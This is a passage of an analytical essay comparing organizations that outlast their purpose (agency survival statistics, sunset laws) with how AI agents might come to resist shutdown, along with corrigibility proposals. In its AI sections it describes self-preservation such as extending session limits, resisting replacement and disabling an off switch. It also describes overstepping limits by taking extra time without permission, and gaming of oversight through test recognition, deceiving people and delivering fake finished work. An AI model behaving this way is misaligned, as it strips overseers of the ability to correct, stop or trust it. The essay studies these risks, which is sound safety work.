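The equation also limits when a system can learn to survive. Soubki and colleagues note that training cannot make a trait more or less common if no output shows it. Training can therefore reinforce staying on directly only if some attempts include an act that keeps the system running, and those attempts score better than the rest. If nobody ever tries to switch the system off during training, there is no such act to reward.

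Some training environments do require survival. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, describe ForageWorld, in which small neural networks must explore, remember where food is and keep a simulated creature alive. Learning to find simulated food does not teach a network that someone could turn off the computer, and the skill would not help it prevent that.

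Training on long tasks is a more plausible source of self-preservation in language-model agents. An agent that gives up halfway through a software job usually fails, so training rewards persistence. It might also reward an agent for restarting a crashed process or extending a time limit. If that limit would end the agent's own session, extending it would be a small act of self-preservation, and it would earn a better score if it let the agent finish the job.

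However, a successful attempt normally ends with the agent reporting that it has finished and then stopping, so an agent trained this way practices stopping each time it succeeds. That should teach it to keep running until the work is done, as the instrumental argument predicts, but not afterwards. Upkeep tasks give less practice at stopping. If an agent runs a simulated shop and is scored on the final balance, staying in business helps until the simulation ends. A model is most likely to learn "keep going" from tasks like this when its designers meant "do the job", much as the game agent learned "go right" when they meant "get the coin".

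None of the studies above measures how often training tasks contain threats of shutdown, and outsiders can rarely check. Training could also encourage self-preservation indirectly, because reinforcing one behaviour can strengthen related ones. The model trained to cheat on tests, for example, became more attentive to graders in tasks outside its training.

Developers can also push in the opposite direction. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction, improved models' behaviour on a broad range of tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the core results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect their artificial training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. If a model came to value accepting shutdown for its own sake,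 as Merton's officials valued their rules, goal displacement would make it easier to switch off.

### Learning self-preservation from text

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including stories about machines that refuse to be switched off and essays explaining why they would. A model could therefore resist the first time someone threatened to shut it down, without ever having gained anything by resisting.

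Højmark and colleagues guarded against this kind of imitation in their experiment. Their invented documents focused on what graders and other authorities wanted and avoided describing AI models acting on it, because a model might simply have copied the behaviour. Their results show that text alone can change a model's behaviour a great deal, since the two copies of the late o3 version differed only in the documents they had learned from. But those documents changed the model's beliefs about what would earn a reward, which is different from giving it a new goal.

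Training text and reward may also work together. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses simple simulations to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's tendencies at the start of reinforcement learning affect what it strengthens. A habit of self-protection learned from fiction might be too rare to matter at first, then become more common if it helped with long tasks. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that reinforcement learning can also move a model's character away from what it learned earlier, so habits from text may fade instead. The paper also appeals to instrumental convergence, the argument that self-preservation is useful for most goals, and if that argument is right, the stories would hardly matter.

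If a model resists shutdown because it is imitating characters from fiction, it should resist more when a prompt resembles those stories, and less when the prompt casts it as a program that shuts down without resisting. A model with a goal of surviving should try to keep itself running in both settings, including by means that no story describes.

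## How often organizations outlast their purpose

Case histories can show how an organization carries on after losing its purpose, but not how often this happens. The best counts cover public bodies, because governments publish lists of their agencies and record when each one ends.

### What two snapshots miss

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first well-known count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of the 175 agencies he found inside US executive departments in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973. Only 27, or 15%, had disappeared.

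Later papers report conflicting figures for this result. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, give the 15%. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, writes that 27 of 421 agencies had ended, or 6%. The 421 includes 246 agencies that Kaufman found in 1973 but not in 1923. These were all alive in 1973 by definition, so adding them makes agencies look even more durable. The right base for a 50-year survival rate is the 175 agencies that existed in 1923. Glor (2013), in a survey of 33 mortality studies titled *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, gives 27%, apparently mistaking the number of agencies for a percentage.

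Even the correct figure makes agencies look too durable because, as Lewis points out, an agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973 appears on neither of Kaufman's lists. Boin and colleagues' data on the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression, cover 63 federal bodies created during his first term. By 1973, 43 of them had ended. A comparison of complete lists from 1923 and 1973 would include only the other 20.

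Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, and those agencies may be less sheltered. He acknowledged that his selection favoured continuity, but later writers often cited him as showing that agencies hardly ever die.

### American agencies since 1946

Lewis avoided the two-snapshot problem by following agencies from the year of their creation. He used the *United States Government Manual*, the federal government's official handbook, to identify 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies, research bodies and some others. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended. The paper gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's short summary of the research. Glor reports two later analyses of the same period, which put the share at 57% and 56%.

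A share like this depends on how long researchers keep watching, because a longer study gives agencies more time to close. The hazard rate adjusts for this by dividing the number of endings by the number of agency-years, counting one for each calendar year of an agency's life. Lewis's data include 251 endings over about 6,550 agency-years, a hazard rate of about 3.8% a year. If that rate held steady, half of any group of new agencies would be gone after 18 years. The same calculation gives about 2.5% a year for the New Deal bodies, even though a larger share of them, 75%, had ended by 2007. Kaufman's 175 agencies disappeared at only about a third of 1% a year.

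Kaufman's and Lewis's results differ partly because they defined an agency's end differently. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone did not count, nor did moving the whole agency into a larger one. Kaufman was stricter, counting an agency as dead only when the boundary around its group of people disappeared.

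Lewis's category of termination covers different kinds of ending. In 1995, Congress closed the Bureau of Mines, dismissed its staff and ended most of its work. That year it also closed the National Biological Service, but moved most of the staff and functions to the US Geological Survey. Glor's figures from an earlier study of changes in the federal government between 1933 and 1982 suggest that the second kind of ending is more common. That study recorded 314 outright terminations and 1,100 cases in which one organization replaced another.

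Functions tend to move to another organization because Congress rarely gives up an activity once a law requires it, and somebody still has to carry out the law. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, quote Hazel O'Leary, then energy secretary, who told Congress in 1996 that most of her department's programmes would continue even if Congress abolished it. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but the figures on replacement support her claim. In such cases the purpose outlasts the organization, the reverse of what happened at the March of Dimes.

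In Lewis's account, most agencies end for political reasons. An agency's hazard rate was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The rate was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the White House, since an agency usually has a defender somewhere in a divided government. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, and temporary agencies ended sooner.

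But party hostility cannot be the whole explanation. Boin and colleagues found that 83% of the New Deal bodies that ended did so while the Democrats, who had created them, held both the presidency and Congress.

These figures, like the short lives of companies, don't show whether organizations try to survive, but they do refute the popular belief that those that try nearly always succeed.

### How the risk changes with age

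Anthony Downs and Theodore Lowi, two influential writers on bureaucracy, held that an agency becomes safer the longer it lasts, because it builds ties with the people it serves. Theories of agency design instead suggest that an agency is safest at birth, while the coalition that created it still holds power, and becomes more vulnerable as that coalition breaks up.

Carpenter and Lewis tested both ideas on Lewis's data and found that neither fits. The risk of termination rises after an agency's creation, peaks at about five years and then falls.

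Carpenter and Lewis explain the peak by how politicians learn. News about an agency is rare and usually bad. Closing an agency is almost impossible to reverse, and it is expensive, with costs that include severance pay for staff and concessions to the agency's supporters. After one scandal in an agency's first year, politicians might reasonably blame bad luck and wait. After several years, repeated failures are better evidence that something is wrong, and a lack of failures is a reason to leave the agency alone. Because closures cost money, there should also be fewer of them when the deficit is high, which is what Carpenter and Lewis found.

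Charities may follow a similar pattern. Glor describes a study of 389 voluntary social service organizations in Toronto, in which the death rate peaked at age five, declined until age ten and then levelled off. No legislature was deciding whether to close them, so politicians' learning can't explain that peak, though donors might learn similarly.

### International organizations

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) counted 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39%, had ceased to exist. Members formally dissolved some, wars between members destroyed others, and still others lapsed when money or demand for their services ran out.

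Organizations with several broad functions lasted longer than those with one narrow purpose. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that broader organizations can shift to other activities when one loses support. The result agrees with Zald and Ash's prediction that movement organizations with broad goals would be more likely to last. But a broad mandate is harder to complete, so a long-lived organization may simply have more left to do.

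Major organizations are also less likely to die than minor ones. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, checked and recoded an existing list of 534 organizations and found that 140, or 26%, had died. The rate was 10% among major organizations, meaning those with a large membership, strong institutions or a substantial staff, and 33% among minor ones. Some major organizations took on new tasks after completing their original ones, as the World Bank and the Organization for European Economic Cooperation did once Western Europe had recovered from the Second World War.

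A large secretariat has more people with jobs to protect, which fits the idea that staff keep organizations going. But governments may also keep a large secretariat because it would be very expensive to rebuild if they needed it again. The difference between 10% and 33% fits both explanations equally well.

An organization can also exist without doing much. According to Dijkstra and Debre, a 2018 study by the political scientist Julia Gray found that only half of international economic organizations were functioning. The rest were either dead or what Gray called "zombies", which keep operating without making progress towards their mandates. Zombies count as survivors in a list of living organizations, but they have not outlived their missions as the March of Dimes did, because their goals are still unmet.

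The share that ends varies a great deal from one kind of organization to another:

| Organizations | Period | Number | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies (Lewis) | 1946–1997 | 426 | 251 | 59% |
| New Deal bodies (Boin and colleagues) | 1933–2007 | 63 | 47 | 75% |
| West German federal agencies (Glor) | 1949–2006 | 140 | 22 | 16% |
| US labour unions (Glor) | 1836–1985 | 621 | 461 | 74% |
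| US trade associations (Glor) | 1900–1983 | 3,339 | 1,091 | 33% |
| Intergovernmental organizations (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni) | 1815–2015 | 561 | 218 | 39% |

The periods and definitions in the table differ too much for a ranking. More than half of the unions that ended had merged with other unions, and their members may have noticed little change. The total for trade associations includes 199 that had disappeared from the records. Still, the table contradicts any general rule that organizations last indefinitely.

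### Why these figures do not measure survival after success

None of these studies recorded whether an organization had reached its goal. They therefore cannot show what share of successful organizations carried on.

Suppose 200 charities reach their goals over 20 years, and half of them close while the other half find new goals. Anyone who then studies only the surviving charities will find 100 that carried on after succeeding and none that closed, so the share that carried on will appear to be 100% instead of 50%.

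Including organizations that closed, as Lewis did, solves only part of the problem, because organizations close for many reasons. If 20 of his 426 agencies had finished their work, the total of 251 closures could be the same whether all 20 had closed or none had.

To measure this directly, researchers would use founding documents to identify organizations whose goals could be completed, establish when each goal was reached, and then follow all of these organizations, including the ones that closed. Most public agencies would be excluded at the first step because their goals are ongoing, such as inspecting mines or keeping statistics. Researchers would also disagree about when a goal was reached. In 1955, for example, the March of Dimes had a polio vaccine but still had thousands of patients to care for.

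### Bodies that closed when their work was over

The closest thing to a measurement of how often organizations outlast their purpose comes from a study of 63 New Deal organizations. Boin and colleagues classed eight of them as relief organizations, set up to deal with the poverty and unemployment of the early 1930s. These eight lasted 8.1 years on average, compared with 31.3 years for the rest. At first they were less likely to end than other organizations of the same age, but after about five years they were more likely to. Boin and colleagues infer that the relief organizations lost their reason to exist as the crisis passed. Legal closing dates played little part in their ending.

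Eight bodies is a very small sample, and the war economy probably did more to end mass unemployment than the relief organizations did. But the government did close those organizations, even though their employees and beneficiaries stood to lose from it.

The International Refugee Organization is a similar case on a larger scale. Governments set it up after the Second World War, and it resettled about a million displaced people before it closed in 1952. Dijkstra and Debre conclude that it ended because its members no longer saw a reason to cooperate on the problem. The members wrote off what they had invested in it, and its officials could not find it a new role. There were still refugees, but the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees was already at work, and it has since expanded beyond its original mandate by taking on climate change. Governments closed one refugee agency and let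 the other expand. Since staff at both presumably wanted much the same thing, their wishes do not seem to have decided the outcome.

Freedom to Marry, a campaign group, is a clearer case of closing after success. The lawyer Evan Wolfson founded it in 2003 to win same-sex couples the right to marry throughout the United States. The Supreme Court granted that right in June 2015. The group then wound down over several months, left its website up as a record of how the campaign had worked, and closed in February 2016. Its goal was specific, and the ruling made it obvious that the group had succeeded.

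Freedom to Marry took some risk by closing, because its victory might not last. In 2022 a Supreme Court justice wrote that the court should reconsider its same-sex marriage ruling, and Congress responded by passing a law protecting existing same-sex marriages. Other organizations campaigned for that law, so Freedom to Marry's absence probably did little harm to its cause.

Members do not always agree that their organization has succeeded. In May 1865, as slavery was ending, William Lloyd Garrison proposed dissolving the American Anti-Slavery Society, which he had helped to found, because he thought its work was done. The members voted him down by 118 to 48, because many of them thought that freedom meant little without civil rights and the vote. Garrison left the presidency and Wendell Phillips took over. The society disbanded in 1870, after the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying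 the vote because of race. Its closure supports the members' own explanation for the 1865 vote over the explanation that they were trying to preserve the society for its own sake.

Leaders can help close an organization that has not succeeded. The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated the routes and fares of American airlines for about 40 years and kept new competitors out. McKinley recounts in *Sunrises without Sunsets* that the board's own chairman joined the campaign to deregulate the industry in the late 1970s. He evidently cared more about air travel than about the board. Congress abolished the board and moved its remaining functions to the Department of Transportation.

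These cases show that organizations can close, but not how often they do, because the list includes only organizations that closed. They do suggest what makes closure easier, such as a goal that outsiders can see has been reached, or a principal who no longer wants to pay.

### Survival that nobody aims at

Salaries, friendships and attachment to routines all give people inside an organization a motive to keep it going. Selection, in which some organizations close and others take their place, requires no such motive. In a 1977 article, "The Population Ecology of Organizations", the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organizations find it hard to change because they have money tied up in equipment, internal groups who would lose from reform, and procedures that everyone has agreed on. Most earlier researchers had assumed that organizations survive by adapting. If Hannan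 and Freeman are right, much of the change in a population of organizations comes from selection.

Suppose that 100 charities open in the same year. Half have cautious treasurers who save a year's income, and half spend what they receive. Then a recession cuts donations, and most of the charities without savings close. Nearly all the remaining charities hold large reserves, though none of them changed its behaviour. An observer who arrives afterwards may conclude that charities hoard money in order to survive, but the treasurers may have saved because they were cautious in general.

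Selection can also make organizations appear to become safer with age. Imagine 100 new agencies. Fifty are fragile and have a 20% chance of closing each year, and the other 50 are sturdy and have a 2% chance. The overall chance of closing is 11% in the first year. After ten years, only about 5 fragile agencies and 41 sturdy ones remain, and the overall chance has fallen to about 4%, even though no agency has become better at protecting itself. The fall in risk that Carpenter and Lewis found after year five could come partly from this sorting.

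In a 1984 article, Hannan and Freeman argued that selection favours organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Both require stable routines, which make an organization hard to change. On this account, rigidity is a by-product of the qualities that help organizations survive. It closely resembles the rigidity that Merton traced to officials' attachment to rules, but it can arise without that attachment.

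The theory also implies that changing an organization's core is dangerous, and Glor lists recent change among the factors that researchers have linked to higher mortality. A change of mission may therefore not be a reliable way to survive. The March of Dimes kept losing income and volunteers after it changed its mission, and the Townsend clubs shrank badly. Many other organizations may have tried a new goal, closed soon afterwards and been forgotten. Boin and colleagues, however, think that the ability to adapt keeps public bodies alive over the long run. Both views could be right if change is risky in the short term and occasionally unavoidable.

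Researchers can tell selection from goal displacement by following the same organizations over time. If displacement is the cause, individual organizations should become more concerned with their own survival as they age, whereas if selection is the cause, each should stay much the same while the mix of organizations changes. Most anecdotes about self-serving institutions can't distinguish the two because they describe survivors at a single point in time.

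Selection also affects the argument from organizations to AI. A population full of durable organizations would show only that something had removed the others. It could arise even if none of the organizations wished to survive, so it would not show that pursuing goals leads to such a wish.

### Which AI models developers keep

AI developers choose among models all the time. During training they compare many versions and release a few. They run popular models on large numbers of chips and retire models that cost too much for what they earn. AI models also come closer than charities do to having offspring. Developers use one model's output to train the next, so a successor can pick up its predecessor's habits. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone can copy and modify the model.

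Developers select models mostly for usefulness. A model stays in service if it does its tasks well, costs little to run, passes safety tests and pleases customers. None of these criteria directly favors a wish to survive, and a model that openly fought its replacement would probably be among the first retired. But traits that customers like can keep a model running longer, as happened with GPT-4o, whether or not the model has any goal of its own.

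Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects a worse outcome. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection needs only variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how well variants spread, and that AI systems could meet all three conditions. In his view, competition will push companies and armed forces to hand more decisions to AI systems and supervise them less. Systems that are good at gaining influence, including by deceiving people, will then spread at the expense of more scrupulous ones. This could happen without any developer wanting it, because a company that held back would lose ground to its competitors.

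Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild. Wolves had to look after themselves, but dog breeders chose the tame ones. Developers can likewise choose obedient systems, and even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish machines if customers prefer docile ones. Boudry's exception for AI systems that copy themselves and compete without human control still applies.

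A simple model shows where the two sides differ. Suppose some models would resist shutdown and pass that trait on to their successors. Let *d* be the share of them that developers detect and discard in each generation. Let *a* be the advantage of the rest, meaning how many successors developers build from each of them for every one they build from an ordinary model. The ratio of resisting models to ordinary ones grows from one generation to the next when

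(1 − *d*) × *a* > 1

If developers detect 80% of the resisting models and the undetected ones have a threefold advantage, the left side is 0.6 and the trait dies out. If developers detect only 50%, the left side is 1.5 and the trait spreads. If the undetected models have no advantage (*a* = 1), any detection makes the trait rarer.

Boudry and Friederich in effect expect *d* to be high and *a* to be low, since customers have little use for a machine that will not stop. Hendrycks expects competition to lower *d* by making developers less careful, and to raise *a* by rewarding systems that pursue their tasks aggressively. Neither side has measured *d* or *a*, and both values probably vary between companies.

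Domestication is also less reliable for AI models than for dogs, because breeders could usually tell whether a dog bit people, whereas developers can select only against resistance that shows up in their tests. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test will pass as well as a docile one, so repeated selection favours both good behaviour and the ability to recognize tests. Half of Lewis's agencies would take about 18 years to disappear, but developers replace models within a year or two, so AI models may go through many more rounds of selection in the same time.

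## Sunset clauses and other endings set in advance

A public agency normally lasts until somebody closes it, which takes a majority, time on a crowded agenda and a willingness to face the people who will lose out. A *sunset clause* ends a law, programme or agency on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. An agency with such a clause closes by default, so its supporters have to win a new decision to keep it.

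Suppose 100 agencies reach their end dates. The legislature would vote to close 5 and renew 80, but it cannot agree on the other 15. Sunset clauses change the outcome only for those 15, which would otherwise continue by default, so 80 agencies survive instead of 95. If supporters of the 15 win renewal votes too, the clauses make no difference to how many survive.

Sunset laws may still change how the surviving agencies work. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* describes such laws as usually combining a threat of elimination, which forces lawmakers to act, with guidelines for reviewing past performance. Lawmakers therefore have to examine even a department they would never close, such as highways, every few years.

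Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. According to Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, three more states followed that year and 19 in 1977, and the eventual total was 36. Congress never passed a general sunset law. A bill from the late 1970s would have put most federal programmes on a ten-year cycle. According to the Cato Institute, it had broad support in the Senate but failed in the House.

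### A review cycle in Texas

Texas passed its sunset act in 1977, and 134 state bodies are now on its review schedule. The Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, runs the reviews with about 30 staff. The commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?* sets out the steps. Each agency first submits a report on its own performance and problems. The commission's staff then spend three to eight months interviewing officials, collecting data and taking comments from the public. They ask whether the state still needs the agency, and if so, how well it does its job.

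The staff publish their recommendations, the commission holds a public hearing, and about a month later its members vote on what to propose to the legislature in a bill. If the bill becomes law, the agency usually gets another 12 years. If the bill fails, the agency normally has up to a year to wind down.

Texas's most recent complete sunset cycle covered 12 bodies, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025). Nine were exempt from abolition, so only the departments of criminal justice and information technology and the Texas Lottery Commission were at risk. The legislature renewed the two departments. The review of the Lottery Commission found that its members had often been passive in carrying out critical functions and had left the agency without clear direction. The Sunset Advisory Commission ordered a second review, of the agency's leadership.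 After a series of missteps by the agency, legislators let its renewal bill fail.

The Texas Lottery Commission was abolished by default on 1 September 2025 because the legislature had not passed a bill to renew it. A separate law moved the lottery itself to the Department of Licensing and Regulation and gave it an end date in 2029. In the same session, the legislature also failed to pass a renewal bill for the Texas Ethics Commission, but that body is exempt from abolition, so it continued, with its next review in 12 years.

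The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2012) tabulates the result of every review up to 2011 except 34 reviews of bodies that were exempt from abolition or that the legislature took off the schedule.

| Legislative sessions | Reviews | Continued | Abolished | Abolished, functions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 26 | 13 (50%) | 7 | 6 |
| 1981–2011 | 391 | 326 (83%) | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 417 | 339 (81%) | 37 | 41 |

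The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists a total of 603 reviews, 42 abolitions and 54 consolidations by September 2025. The 152 reviews since 2011 therefore led to only five outright abolitions.

If an agency is reviewed every 12 years and has an 81% chance of surviving each review, its risk of ending is about 1.7% a year. That is less than half the rate for the federal agencies in Lewis's data, which were not subject to a general sunset law. The comparison is rough, because Texas can also close agencies outside the reviews, and state and federal agencies do different work. Texas agencies might also have lasted even longer without the law. But nothing in these figures suggests that routine sunset reviews make agencies short-lived.

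One reason is that the threat of closure isn't always credible. In 2009, bills to renew six Texas bodies, including the departments of transportation and insurance, failed. The legislature kept all six going for another two years. Every state needs someone to look after its roads, and the transportation department's officials presumably knew that.

### Why the effect fades

*The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) collected results from 35 states for Common Cause, a citizens' group that campaigned for sunset laws. Those states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies since 1976 and closed almost one in five. Daniels puts the number closed by then at 271, and the total by January 1989 at 325. If both counts are complete, more than four-fifths of those closures came in about the first six years. Texas fits the pattern, since half of the agencies in its first round of reviews ended and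 far fewer did after that.

The early reviews may have cleared out boards that hardly anyone wanted. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* gives that explanation and adds another, that agencies "learned how to survive review". Both could be true. The laws had done their job if no useless agencies were left to close, but if agencies had become better at passing reviews, some useless ones could have remained.

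The Archbridge summary also reports an estimate by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt that adopting sunset provisions raised a state's output per person by about 27% within ten years. That is far too large to be plausible for laws that mostly started by covering licensing boards and other regulators. The estimate is much smaller when Jones and Quandt drop states without a good match for comparison, and some groups of states show no gain or a loss.

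Closures are also an incomplete measure of whether sunset laws shrink government. Florida closed 90 agencies under its law and created 104 new ones.

### Lobbying for renewal

A renewal vote gives an agency's supporters a reason to organize. Many of the agencies under review license a profession, and its members often have more at stake than any one customer. In 70% of the states that Stephens surveyed, the average public hearing drew 25 people or fewer. A third of the survey's respondents heard only from licensed professionals. In seven states, the agency under review played a major role in preparing its own evaluation.

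North Carolina's sunset law did not survive pressure from the professions under review. In 1981 the state's sunset commission was reviewing the boards that oversee lawyers and doctors, and both professions disliked its recommendations. The legislature took away the commission's staff and repealed the automatic end dates. Legislators also complained about the cost and the time, but so did legislators in Colorado and Maryland, who kept their laws and amended them.

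In Texas, Common Cause compared campaign contributions with the share of the commission's recommendations that legislators adopted in 1979. Legislators adopted the smallest shares for lawyers and estate agents, the two professions that had given them the most money. This is a correlation from a single session, and both professions may also have had good arguments.

By 1993 Governor Ann Richards of Texas was calling sunset review "the lobbyists' full-employment act". Lobbyists were using the review of the state's insurance regulator to undo her changes there. McNeely explains in *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* that a renewal bill has to pass, so people attach other causes to it, such as deregulating telephone companies. Richards and the leaders of both houses backed a bill to abolish sunset reviews, but the Sunset Advisory Commission survived. Unlike the agencies it reviews,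 it continues unless the legislature passes a bill to end it.

By 1990, 12 of the 36 states with sunset laws had repealed or suspended them, according to a study by Richard Kearney that Daniels summarizes. Lobbying does not account for most of these repeals. All of the 12 states except Illinois had legislatures with little capacity to carry out the reviews, often with part-time members and few professional staff. An earlier study had found that states with less professional legislatures, which were less able to do this work, were also more likely to adopt sunset laws.

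The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) reports that South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than the closures brought in. It also cites a 2001 survey in which 32 of 45 states had tried a sunset process and half of those had dropped it. The Mercatus Center counts only five repeals by 2014, so the total evidently depends on what qualifies as a sunset law and as a repeal.

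### Organizations meant to be temporary

Most Texas agencies do permanent work that is reconsidered on a set date, but other bodies are temporary from the start. In Lewis's model of federal agencies, temporary agencies end at about 3.7 times the rate of others (a coefficient of 1.30 on the logarithm of the hazard rate), with such things as war, unemployment and party control held constant. Allowing for sampling error, the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 7. If an ordinary agency had a 4% chance of ending each year, a temporary one would have a nearly 15% chance. Half of the temporary agencies would be gone in a little over four years, compared with 17 years for the others.

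Temporary agencies may close because their tasks end rather than because a clause sets an end date. Lewis describes these agencies as having a "discrete, time-bound function" and gives the Resolution Trust Corporation as an example. Congress created it in 1989 to sell off the assets of failed savings banks, and it closed at the end of 1995. An agency with that job would have run out of things to sell even without an end date. The New Deal's relief bodies also closed early, mostly for reasons other than legal closing dates. To isolate the effect of the clause, researchers would have to compare agencies with similar tasks, some with end dates and some without. Lewis's model does not include this comparison.

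International treaties provide little evidence about whether expiry dates work. Of the 218 defunct intergovernmental organizations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identified, only four ended because their founding treaty expired. The treaty of the European Coal and Steel Community expired in 2002 after 50 years, by which time the European Community was ready to take over its work. The number may be small because few of the treaties had an expiry date. Judging whether such dates work would require knowing how many organizations with an expiry date outlived it.

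Private foundations are a stronger test in one respect, because a foundation with a large endowment can last indefinitely without pleasing donors or voters, so closing it depends almost entirely on the people who run it. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at Sears, Roebuck, disliked perpetual foundations and required his own to spend all its money within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the trustees closed it in 1948, nine years early. The duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney founded The Atlantic Philanthropies, which gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020. In 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would close at the end of 2045. It had previously planned to continue for 20 years after its founders' deaths.

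Spending the endowment works better than setting an end date in a statute because it is hard to undo. Trustees who change their minds in the final year have no money left to keep the foundation open. But these founders wanted their foundations to close and chose trustees accordingly, so the cases are weak evidence of how an end date affects an organization whose leaders want it to continue.

After a temporary government body closes, some of its people can continue much of its work with new funding. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and it closed on schedule in October 2021. That same month its chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, launched a private organization to carry on similar work, and the commission's executive director went on to run it.

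President Trump's order of January 2025 set an end date of 4 July 2026 for the temporary organization of the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut federal jobs and contracts. In November 2025, eight months before that date, the head of the federal personnel office told Reuters that the department no longer existed as a centralized body. Several of its prominent members had already moved to other government posts, though the end date had not forced them to leave. The same order had also set up a permanent office, the US DOGE Service, with no end date.

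### Limits on an AI agent's task, time or budget

Developers already set endings for AI agents. An agent fixing a bug might get one hour, a fixed computing budget, and a password that expires the same evening. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that even very capable AI could work this way, as separate services that each do a bounded task with bounded time and resources. Nobody would then need to build a single agent with lasting goals.

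An expiring password works much like a sunset clause. An AI agent loses access unless somebody renews the password, so its work ends even if the operator forgets about the agent.

The main objection is that such limits restrict what an agent can do but may not change its goals. If its goal is to fix the fault and the hour is nearly over, it has a reason to ask for more time or take it without permission. An agent whose goal was only to do as much as it could within the hour would have no such reason, but its developers would have to give it that goal. Even when a task has a clear end, an agent may be unsure whether it has finished.

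Customers who want an agent to run for weeks won't want to approve it every hour, so they may set its permissions to renew automatically. The agent would then continue until somebody stops it, as it would without these limits.

### Agents that want to be shut down

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed a more radical design in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024). Their agent's final goal is to be shut down. Its developers prevent it from reaching that goal until it has done something useful, such as designing a new battery, so it does the work in order to be shut down. The agent would then have reason to preserve itself only until it could shut itself down.

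The design also gives developers a warning if their security is too weak. If Goldstein and Robinson's agent became capable of breaking through that security, it would use this ability to reach the off switch, whereas an ordinary agent might use it to escape. The developers would then discover the problem when they found the agent switched off.

An agent that prefers to be shut down may find quicker ways to bring that about than doing good work. Nate Soares and colleagues pointed out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that such an agent would have a reason to make people press the shutdown button, for instance by frightening them. It might also hand over a battery design that looked finished but did not work. Developers could respond by checking the work more carefully and by making shutdown easy to obtain when the agent behaved badly. But these remedies conflict, because if bad behaviour reliably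 leads to shutdown, the agent has less reason to do the work.

How developers define the goal also matters. An agent whose goal is to be off at some point can fully achieve it by shutting down. If the goal is to stay off forever, shutting down isn't enough, and the agent might try to make sure nobody could ever restart it.

### Agents that do not trade one lifespan for another

Elliott Thornley, who proved the theorem about shutdown buttons, suggests an agent that neither seeks shutdown nor avoids it. The agent has preferences between two outcomes only if it runs for the same length of time in both. For example, it prefers doing more work to doing less before a shutdown at noon, and likewise before one at midnight. But it has no preference between any outcome in which it is shut down at noon and any in which it is shut down at midnight.

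Suppose an agent will achieve 2 units of value if it stops at noon and 10 if it stops at midnight, and each is equally likely. It can spend 1 unit to disable its off switch and be sure of lasting until midnight. An ordinary agent expects 6 if it does nothing and 9 if it pays, so it pays. Thornley's agent compares the options one lifespan at a time:

| | Stops at noon | Stops at midnight |
|---|---|---|
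| Leaves the switch alone | 2 | 10 |
| Pays to disable it | 1 | 9 |

Paying makes it worse off in both columns, so it leaves the switch alone. The extra chance of reaching midnight does not count in favour of paying, because counting it would mean trading a shorter life for a longer one.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that was indifferent between stopping at noon with 2 and stopping at midnight with 10 would prefer midnight if the 10 were raised to 11, but Thornley's agent would still have no preference. His theorem describes agents that prefer their prospects with the button pressed or with it unpressed, so it gives no reason to expect this agent to interfere with the button.

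In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues tried to train such agents in a simple grid world. The agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The new reward was based on the share of coins they collected out of those available in a run of the length they chose, and it shrank each time they chose the same length again. Agents trained with this reward varied the length of their runs and still collected coins efficiently, while those with an ordinary reward learned to choose the length that offered the most coins.

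Thornley's proposal is weakest where resisting shutdown uses no time or resources. He argues that resistance nearly always uses some, which is enough to deter his agent. But some useful actions also make an agent harder to stop. If copying itself to a second computer let the agent work faster, it would get more done whether it was shut down at noon or at midnight, so it would make the copy. Its operators would then have to switch off two machines, even though the agent never tried to keep itself running longer.

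### Who decides on renewal

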